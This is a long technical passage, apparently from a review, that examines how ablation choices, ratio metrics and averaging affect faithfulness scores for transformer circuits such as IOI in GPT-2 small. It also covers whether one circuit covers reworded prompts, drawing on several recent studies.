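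Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders rescored the circuit using other reasonable procedures and got scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

| Change in procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
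|---|---|
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging over more three-name sentences for mean ablation | Higher |
| Ablating edges instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Testing sentences that name the subject first | Higher than for sentences that name the indirect object first |
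| Calculating a percentage for each sentence, then averaging | Higher |

Two of these effects may have the same cause. Mean ablation over a single sentence is the same as resample ablation, and an average over a few sentences still reflects the particular names in them. Those names have less influence on the average in larger sets, which would explain why the score keeps rising as the set grows. Wang and colleagues used only about seven sentences per template.

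A circuit for recalling facts about athletes shows how misleading a replacement can be. Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport, which is always football, baseball or basketball, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about that accuracy. Under resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The ablated parts were supplying a wrong answer instead of no answer. (The researchers who described this circuit were looking for the place where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute them.)

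*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, calls this effect spoofing and distinguishes it from deletion, which is the loss of the information that the component carried. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant a\* that changes the model's predictions least over the whole task:

a\* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X, a) is the model's prediction on input X when the component outputs a, and L measures how far that is from the normal prediction. The constant a\* is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. Resample ablation with a randomly drawn input can't do less damage on average than a\*, because its loss is an average over many possible constants and a\* is the one with the lowest average loss. Any extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

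On the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block did 17.7% as much damage as resample ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. For such a component, about 82% of the loss increase from resample ablation would be spoofing.

The published circuits also look better under optimal ablation. With this method, the best circuits of the same size that Li and Janson found had only 29% lower loss than the published circuit for IOI and 42% lower for greater-than. With the other ablation methods, they found circuits that had fewer edges than the published ones and 84–85% lower loss for IOI and 70–84% lower loss for greater-than.

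Replacements can also leak information that helps the circuit. A corrupted sentence that shares the clean sentence's place and object still supplies both through the ablated edges. Of the two pairings that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used, free pairing allows more spoofing and the original pairing allows more leakage, so they may mislead in opposite directions. When the docstring circuit answered "file", a word found only in the corrupted function, spoofing was probably the cause. But the circuit could still be partly wrong, because the ablated edges could only change the answer if later components read them.

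### When the ablation defines the task

Sometimes there is no single correct ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries each token's position to the attention head. These positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation preserves them and the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes them and makes the edge essential.

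An earlier comparison tested three automatic search methods on this transformer. The methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but their results were checked against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so they seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and checked the results of all three against the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three recovered it perfectly.

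The same question arises for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the components that make the model predict a name. Under mean ablation, the replacement activations supply the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. A circuit built for this narrower task will fail a test of the wider one, even if it is correct for the narrower task.

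### States that no text produces

Ablation can also put a model into an internal state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention do this. Such a state may be harmless, or it may activate a route the model never uses on real text. A circuit could then fail a test, or pass it for the wrong reason.

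Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four models, including GPT-2 small. The routes were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model out of its normal range. Liu and Chen could therefore tell which interventions gave the expected answer only because of a planted route. The distance between the altered state and the nearest normal one did not identify these cases, and on a task of choosing between "he" and "she", it did worse than chance in every model.

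A test of later neurons was more successful. It holds each neuron within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. In the original models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical preference.

This is only partly reassuring. The test detected 80–94% of planted cases where individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those where only their combination was abnormal. It covers only MLP neurons at the last position, whereas the IOI explanation consists of attention heads. The interventions also changed the model's state at only one position, while testing a circuit means ablating nearly everything outside it.

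The results are also a reason to be cautious about optimal ablation. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention on a model with planted routes, the intervention often learned to use those routes. On the "he" or "she" task, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted routes, except when Liu and Chen had designed the routes to keep every neuron in its normal range. Optimal ablation also trains its replacement values, and it trains many of them together when it scores a circuit. A circuit that passes only under optimal ablation might therefore be relying on a similar shortcut, though Liu and Chen didn't test this.

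### Dividing by a small effect

A score can also look terrible because the model itself barely responds to the input. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that this explains most extremely poor scores on single inputs. They define

unfaithfulness = |1 − Q_C / Q_M|

where Q_M is the change in the model's score when the clean input replaces the corrupted one, and Q_C is the same change for the circuit. The ideal value is 0. In this example, the circuit is off by 0.5 on both inputs:

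| | Strong effect | Weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model's effect, Q_M | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Circuit's effect, Q_C | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Absolute error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.125 | 5 |
| KL divergence, if these are logit differences between two names | 0.003 | 0.031 |

This could explain why Miller and colleagues found single IOI sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It explains the spread among ordinary sentences less convincingly. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, even though the model's logit difference averages about 3.55, far from zero.

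Wu and colleagues studied the problem in GPT-2 small, mainly on subject-verb agreement, where a plural subject should take a plural verb. They searched for a separate circuit for each sentence, so averaging over other sentences could not cause a circuit to fail. With a target of 826 edges, most sentences of one template scored well, but one scored about 20. The same sentence scored 0.267 with only 31 edges and around 80 at some larger sizes.

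A small circuit can match the model on one sentence by coincidence, so Wu and colleagues gave each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger size.

They measure effects on this task as differences in probability, so the model's effect and the circuit's can differ by at most 2. Unfaithfulness can therefore reach 20 only if the model's effect is 0.1 or smaller, and 80 only if it is 0.025 or smaller. The most extreme scores had to come from sentences where the model's effect was very small, so the correlation they report between weak effects and poor scores is partly built into the formula. Their better evidence is that the absolute error usually shrank as the model's effect did.

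### Selective contribution scaling

The absolute error shrinks more slowly than the effect, which Wu and colleagues attribute to what they call selective contribution scaling. They score each edge by how much it contributes as the input changes gradually from the corrupted version to the clean one. When the model responds more strongly, the few most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more.

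Suppose the scores of the edges in a circuit total 8.0 on a strong input, and those of the edges outside it total 1.0. The circuit then contains 89% of the total score. On a weak input, the totals might be 0.8 and 0.7, and a circuit of the same size would contain only 53%.

The evidence consists of rank correlations for three tasks (subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than) in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, over many templates and circuit sizes. When effects were weaker, edges outside the circuit generally held a larger share of the total score, and circuits were less faithful. Many of the correlations were not significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to templates on which nearly every circuit already matched the model. On greater-than, the absolute error first rose with the effect and then fell, so they excluded the inputs with the largest effects from this correlation, which makes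 the result less convincing. They also did not test whether changing how much the minor edges contribute would change the score.

Wu and colleagues call the variation largely benign. But if selective contribution scaling is right, the edges outside the circuit matter more on weak inputs, so the circuit is a less complete account of how the model handles them, even though the formula exaggerates the problem.

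A small error can also change the answer when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the model's logit difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 0.4, the error is again only 0.5, but the model favours "John" and the circuit "Mary". Zhang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit usually gives the right name when GPT-2 small gives the wrong one. A small denominator can't explain that result, because they counted which name had the higher logit in each. The error is harmless for a claim about the typical strength of a behaviour, but not for a claim about which name the model will predict.

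For a whole set of inputs, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, so that weak inputs don't dominate. In the example above, the totals are 4.1 for both the model and the circuit, which gives 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 87.5% and 600%, gives 344%. Using totals hides both errors because they cancel out, and averaging the percentages greatly exaggerates the error on the weak input. Dividing the total absolute error by the model's total effect avoids both problems and gives an error of 24%.

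### Failures measured by KL divergence

KL divergence is calculated without dividing by the size of the model's effect. In the example, KL divergence is about 12 times as large for the weak input as for the strong one, whereas unfaithfulness is 40 times as large. Even the larger divergence, 0.031, is tiny compared with the maximum of 8.83 that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for IOI with the original pairing.

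The argument about small effects therefore doesn't explain these failures. Wu and colleagues left KL divergence out of their reported results because rounding turned some of Pythia-160M's probabilities into exact zeros, which made the divergence infinite. They say their KL experiments gave qualitatively similar results, but they don't show those results.

The ablation method is a more likely cause. Li and Janson measured loss by KL divergence, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did, and for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the best loss they found was 88% lower under optimal ablation than under resample ablation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used resample ablation, so spoofing could account for much of the divergence they measured. Rerunning their worst pairs under optimal ablation would show how much.

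### Inputs outside the explanation's scope

An input from one task can't refute an explanation of a different task. Whether a failure counts against the explanation depends on what the original evidence supported.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The lowest level, association, shows that a component's activity correlates with a behaviour. The next, intervention, shows that changing the component changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. The highest, counterfactual, concerns a particular case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it obeyed.

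According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit supports a claim about the ablation's effect on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. They ask researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which rival explanations their evidence can't rule out.

The narrower claim about the IOI circuit concerns only its average logit difference over 15 templates, under mean ablation with three-name sentences. One rival, the 13-head circuit, matches the model's average more closely. Failures on sentences that repeat both names are evidence against the algorithm the circuit is said to implement, but not against the claim about the average.

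A researcher could also protect the circuit by narrowing its scope after each failure. They might first claim that it applies only when one name repeats, then exclude prompts in which someone gives a kiss or a necklace, and then exclude prompts that the model answers incorrectly. With enough exceptions, the claim would be nearly circular, because its scope would be defined by where the circuit works.

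Some exceptions are worse than others. We can check whether only one name repeats without running the model, and S2 Hacking explains why the circuit goes wrong when both names repeat. The exception for romantic objects is just as easy to check, but nobody has shown what mechanism causes it. The exception for wrong answers is the worst, because we have to run the model to find out whether the explanation applies.

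Wu and colleagues found that a model often uses different circuits for different sentence templates, and they suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. Researchers could then measure a circuit's scope. They show how a circuit can fail outside its scope with two agreement sentences whose circuits shared only about 13% of their edges. On the second sentence, the model favoured verbs of the right number by 0.120 in probability, and the sentence's own circuit favoured them by 0.072. The first sentence's circuit favoured verbs of the wrong number by 0.224.

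However, we can't use the definition to show that a circuit generalises, because any input that uses a different circuit automatically belongs to a different task. The definition would be more useful with a rule for predicting from the text which inputs belong to the same task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled rule exists yet.

### Checks that separate the cases

Four checks help to show where a failure comes from:

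| Check | Result that suggests a problem with the test | Result that suggests a problem with the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit again under a second ablation | The mismatch disappears, or the circuit's answer follows the corrupted input | The mismatch stays about the same |
| Report the absolute error and the ratio, along with the model's own effect | The ratio is extreme, but the absolute error and the model's effect are both small | The absolute error is large compared with the model's usual effect |
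| Run the model and the circuit side by side on the same input | Both give the same answer with a similar margin | They give different answers, or very different margins |
| Include a control input with a similar change but without the suspected cause | The circuit also fails on the control | The circuit fails only when the suspected cause is present |

Optimal ablation is a useful second method. The recipe in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves. *MIB* trains the values on the right answers, whereas Li and Janson train them on the model's own predictions. Li and Janson's version is better suited to testing faithfulness, because a faithful circuit must also reproduce the model's mistakes.

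Researchers should vary the positions they ablate as well as the replacement values, because changing the values alone won't expose every problem with an ablation. S2 Hacking, for example, depends on where the researcher ablates the Duplicate Token Heads, so it could persist under any replacement that carries no information about the input.

On the TripleIO sentences, which mention the indirect object three times, the circuit's unfaithfulness is about 1.59 and its absolute error is 1.947. That error is more than half of the model's usual logit difference of 3.55, so a small denominator doesn't explain the unfaithfulness score. On average, both the model and the circuit give "Mary" the higher logit, so comparing only their preferred names could miss the failure. The circuit matched the model much more closely when it received information from the repeated mentions of "Mary", which suggests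 that the published circuit lacks connections it needs on these sentences. As a control, a researcher could add the extra mentions of "John" instead and check whether the circuit still matches the model.

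## Does one circuit cover every phrasing of a task?

Most automatic methods score each edge on every example, average the scores over the dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. This gives one circuit per dataset, whether or not the model handles all the examples in the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, based on differences in the edges and their scores. Two circuits with different edges might still do the same job, so a stronger test is to run each circuit on the other template's sentences.

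### Running circuits on reworded prompts

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this transfer test on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists what several boxes contain, and the model has to complete a sentence about one of them. For example, the prompt might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "medicine".

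They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the number of people or boxes, the sentence structure or the vocabulary. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on 200 others. The score f is the faithfulness ratio, for which 1 is a perfect match. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits found on variants i and j, then

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, j) − f(Cᵢ, j)

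Both circuits face the same prompts, so a difficult variant doesn't produce a shortfall merely by being difficult.

A circuit's score also depends on which prompts are in the test set. To measure this, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples from a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both and recorded the difference between the two scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the variant's noise floor at the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. The median noise floor was 0.056. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds both variants' noise floors.

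| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Its largest failures came from changing which box the prompt asks about. With eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B gave these scores:

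| Circuit found on prompts about | Score on the first box | Score on the last box |
|---|---|---|
| The first box | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| The last box | 1.22 | 0.93 |

On prompts about the last box, that variant's own circuit scores 0.93 and the first-box circuit scores 0.27, a shortfall of 0.66. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80.) When the last-box circuit is tested on first-box prompts, the shortfall is −0.42, which counts as a successful transfer.

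A circuit can therefore pass this measure even if it outperforms the model. In the most extreme case, the circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a transfer, although the eight-box circuit's effect is nearly twice the model's. If we measured the distance from 1 instead, this pair would fail in both directions. But Qwen2.5-7B answers only 67.8% of the two-box prompts correctly, so part of the excess may come from dividing by a small effect.

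Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail both ways as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Some of these failures are narrow. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the last box, for example, falls short on prompts about the fourth box by only 0.059, barely above the noise floor. That floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts, but not from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. The second choice matters, because circuits found on two halves of the same variant had a Jaccard overlap (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) of only 0.58. A second circuit from the same variant might therefore have a shortfall too.

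The most consistent failure came from replacing names with letters in IOI. In all three models, the circuit for each version failed on the other. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on name prompts, where the name circuit scored 0.73. However, the letter prompts also changed the wording around the names. They call the people "Person X" and "Person Y" and end in "gave a drink to Person". Because "Person" appeared earlier, an induction head could attend to the letters that followed it. An ordinary IOI sentence ends in "to", and the earlier "to" is followed by "the", not a name. The model may therefore have an additional way to find the candidates in the letter prompts.

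### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit found on many phrasings at once could hide such differences. To show this, Rai and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks in equal numbers, found one circuit for the mixture and tested it on each task separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, addition and entity binding gave these scores:

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
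| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are each useless for the other's task, but the mixed circuit performs each task at least as well as that task's own circuit. It does this by combining the two. Of its edges, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

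Averaging causes this. Suppose one edge scores 8 on addition and 0 on entity binding, another scores 0 and 8, and a third scores 0.5 on both. The averages are 4, 4 and 0.5, so the search keeps the first two edges. Even in GPT-2 small, 5% of the edges is about 1,600, so a circuit of that size has room for both tasks' edges. On an addition prompt, the circuit has all the edges for addition, and the extra ones need not do any harm.

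The two tasks don't have to be equally common in the examples used to find a circuit. Rai and colleagues looked for circuits in GPT-2 small using IOI and sequence completion examples mixed in different proportions. When IOI made up 30% of the examples, the resulting circuit scored 88% as high on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. At 40%, it did just as well.

The result depends on how the search scores edges. With a cruder scoring method, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had mostly kept the edges for addition. Still, because one circuit can be faithful to two tasks that use different mechanisms, a high score over 15 templates doesn't show that the model handles all 15 the same way.

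### Grouping the examples first

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, adds a step before the search. It sorts the examples into groups that seem to use the same mechanism and then finds a circuit for each group. Their version of the sorting step works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on each example.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
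3. Compress each example's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers and group examples with similar numbers.

The method uses no task or variant labels. When the researchers mixed examples from different tasks, every group it formed contained examples of only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the sequence-completion groups scored near zero on almost all IOI examples, and the IOI circuits did equally badly on sequence completion. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes did not show this difference between tasks.

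The results within a task are less clear. For the seven pairs of variants that failed both ways, all the IOI examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant. But only four of these pairs gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when the examples were grouped randomly. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping.

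Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups by hand, because the method otherwise divided sets of two or three variants into a median of ten. Someone who doesn't already know how many mechanisms to look for can't do this. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses to test and leave open how to decide which group a new example belongs to.

### A circuit for each prompt

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. They found that the circuits in GPT-2 small fall into two families, depending on the order of the names. Those in Pythia-160M fall into more, smaller families, depending on the wording of the template, such as whether the sentence begins with "While" or "Then". A set of templates that covers the important variation in one model may therefore miss it in another.

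These families depend on how the method defines a circuit. It counts two circuits as different if the same heads exchange different signals, which accounts for much of the difference in GPT-2 small. Name Mover 9.9 copies the indirect object in both orders, but the combined signals that direct its attention in one order point partly opposite to those in the other. An explanation of how 9.9 finds the right name would therefore need two versions, even though the list of heads in the circuit would hardly change.

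The same pattern appears across languages. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The heads were largely the same in every language, but some signals between them were specific to one language.

Franco and colleagues did not run one family's circuit on the other family's prompts. The results from Rai and colleagues partly fill this gap, because two of their variants differ only in the order of the names. For GPT-2 small, the scores were:

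| Circuit found on sentences with | Score, indirect object first | Score, subject first |
|---|---|---|
| The indirect object first | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| The subject first | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The subject-first circuit does almost as well on the other order as that order's own circuit, but the other order's circuit fails on subject-first sentences. The researchers found the same pattern when they scored each edge by ablating it directly. The two orders seem to share one mechanism, with an addition for subject-first sentences, rather than use separate ones. The addition could be the "second item in a pair" cue that Franco and colleagues describe. Nobody has tested whether that cue accounts for the missing 0.33.

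In GPT-2 small, circuits also transferred in only one direction between ordinary sentences and sentences that mention the indirect object twice. The circuit for ordinary sentences covered the double-mention sentences, which fits the reuse of heads on DoubleIO, but the circuit for double-mention sentences did not cover ordinary ones.

### Circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences between circuits often come from the search method rather than the model. The researchers kept the task and the prompt format fixed and changed only how common the words were.

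The task is a version of the repeated random sequence. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the target should come next. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often words occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each band contained 703 lowercase words, with the same distribution of lengths. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers used ACDC, the method that removes edges one at a time, to find three circuits for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

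The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, those for rare words had more edges, and in every model two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so running the search again on new examples from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band.

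Makou and colleagues then counted how many of the five conditions each edge was selected in. Edges selected in all five recovered only 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Edges selected in at least three recovered 99% or more in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges shared by most of the circuits therefore account for nearly all of their accuracy, though some of these edges are missing from one or two circuits.

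Redundancy could explain this. When two edges feed an OR, ACDC keeps only one, and small differences between the examples may decide which. Searches would then return different edges even though the model works the same way each time. Circuits found on different samples from the same band were also about as accurate on each other's test examples as on their own, with between 99.0% and 101.7% of their original accuracy.

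Another test started with the edges common to all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. The second gain was 97% of the first, and this share ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. If each band had its own mechanism, the added edges should have helped the other bands much less.

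It is not entirely clear which edges Makou and colleagues added. They describe them as edges selected in only one condition, but they also report that such edges contribute almost nothing. In every model, the gain equals the entire difference between the common edges and the full circuit, so they probably added all the remaining edges in the band's circuit. If so, the result would still show that the full circuits transfer well, but it would be little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

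They also replaced each model's internal state at the last position with its state from a prompt in another band. The four larger models then gave that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model found it in the same way for both prompts.

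### Keeping single edges or whole components

Researchers disagree about circuits, perhaps partly because they keep different edges when they test one. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit and ablates all others. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 100 later components and only one of those edges is in the circuit, edge-level evaluation keeps that edge, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

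Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions at both edge level and source level. Accuracy was higher at source level in every model, by 22 percentage points in the smallest and 85 in the largest. In the largest model, these edges alone reached only about 12% accuracy, but adding all the other outgoing edges of the same components raised it to about 97%. That is higher than the 88% that the full circuits averaged at edge level.

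Source-level evaluation can therefore hide differences between circuits. It treats circuits that select different edges from the same heads as identical, and a circuit that lacks most of the necessary edges can still look nearly complete. Source-level results are reasonable evidence that certain heads are sufficient, but not of how those heads are connected.

The difference does not always go in this direction. On the IOI circuit, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that ablating edges gave a higher score than ablating whole heads. They measured the logit difference, which falls when a kept head's output favours the wrong name.

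### Could the tests have found a second mechanism?

Good transfer between bands would be weak evidence for a single mechanism if the tests could not detect two mechanisms where they exist. Makou and colleagues checked this by training ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. One rule requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, and the other requires it to ignore the earlier text and answer from a table it memorised in training.

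Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse. The researchers had therefore confirmed two mechanisms before searching for any circuits. They then applied the same search and tests as before:

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Transfer |
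|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different examples | 0.789 | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Different rules | 0.211 | Accuracy of 57.7%; added edges gave no benefit |

The models had to choose between the two rules' answers, so 57.7% is not far above guessing. The tests can clearly detect two mechanisms that use mostly different components, but this case was easy because heads did one job and MLP blocks did the other. The tests might not detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads, as the two families of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small do.

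Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. The model had to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase whose nearest noun has the wrong number, like "the dog near the trees". They compared three bands with nouns of matching length. Circuits again transferred well between bands: added edges helped other bands 94–99% as much as they helped their own. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6–103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average.

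However, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger. The results on the second task therefore support the claim that repeated searches find different circuits that work equally well, but they provide little evidence that word frequency affects circuit structure.

Frequency may still have a small effect on the mechanism. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers found advantages of 1.6–2.9 points, which were statistically significant in all five models. They attribute these to resample ablation, because the advantage vanished under zero ablation, which replaces outputs with zeros. But zero ablation reduced the three largest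 models to nearly chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, those models had a larger average advantage, about 5–7 points, but it was not significant.

The search also included or excluded each edge for the whole prompt, so it could not find a mechanism that uses the same edge at different positions. S2 Hacking in the IOI circuit depends on this kind of difference. Franco and colleagues found different signals passing between the same components, which the tests did not look for either.

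### Why the studies reach different conclusions

In the copying task, the target's position and the rule stay the same whether the words are common or rare, so there is little reason for a model to need a second mechanism. Rai and colleagues, by contrast, changed the number of candidates, the position of the answer and the sentence structure, all of which could affect how a model finds the answer. In their sequence-completion task, which is the closest to copying, circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

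The two studies also measured success differently. Makou and colleagues mainly counted right answers, while Rai and colleagues compared logit differences. If the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit can still rank the right answer first, so accuracy would show no problem even though the faithfulness ratio might be only 0.25. Counting right answers might therefore have missed some of the differences that Rai and colleagues found.

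Neither study supports using overlap alone to count mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' results, median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, so overlap couldn't distinguish these two groups. The median was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, which is not far below the 0.58 for two halves of the same variant.

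Failure to transfer is stronger evidence, although a failure in only one direction has a simpler explanation. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. All the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared within a model had about the same number of edges, so size can't explain the 86 cases in which transfer failed in only one direction. But the search might still keep edges for a harder variant that an easier one barely needs, and both could use the same basic mechanism.

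### What would count as a second mechanism?

If a model really used different mechanisms for two sets of inputs, Makou and colleagues would expect circuits to transfer badly from one set to the other. They would also expect that ablating the parts specific to one set would hurt performance on that set in particular, and that swapping internal states between the sets would fail.

The transfer test should be compared with repeated searches on the same variant. If two circuits found in separate searches on letter prompts fail on each other's examples as badly as a name circuit does, the difference between names and letters doesn't explain the failure. The transfer result should also hold from names to letters and from letters to names, with edge-level evaluation, and for larger circuits, since a circuit limited to 5% of the edges may leave out something that both variants use.

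Ablation in the full model provides more direct evidence. If removing one set of edges makes GPT-2 small fail on letters but not names, and removing another does the reverse, the model must depend on different parts in the two cases. The two-rule models passed this kind of test, but nobody has reported one for the seven pairs that failed both ways. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because other heads can take over from the ones removed, as the Backup Name Movers do.

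A second mechanism might also use the same heads differently, in which case neither edges nor ablation would reveal it. To test this for name order in GPT-2 small, a researcher could take the signals that direct head 9.9 in a sentence with the subject first and patch them into a sentence with the indirect object first. If the signals mark the second name in the pair, 9.9 should now attend to the subject, which comes second in the new sentence. If they mark the indirect object itself, 9.9 should still attend to the indirect object. Attention to the subject would show that GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by a rule that works for only one order, even though the same head copies the name in both.
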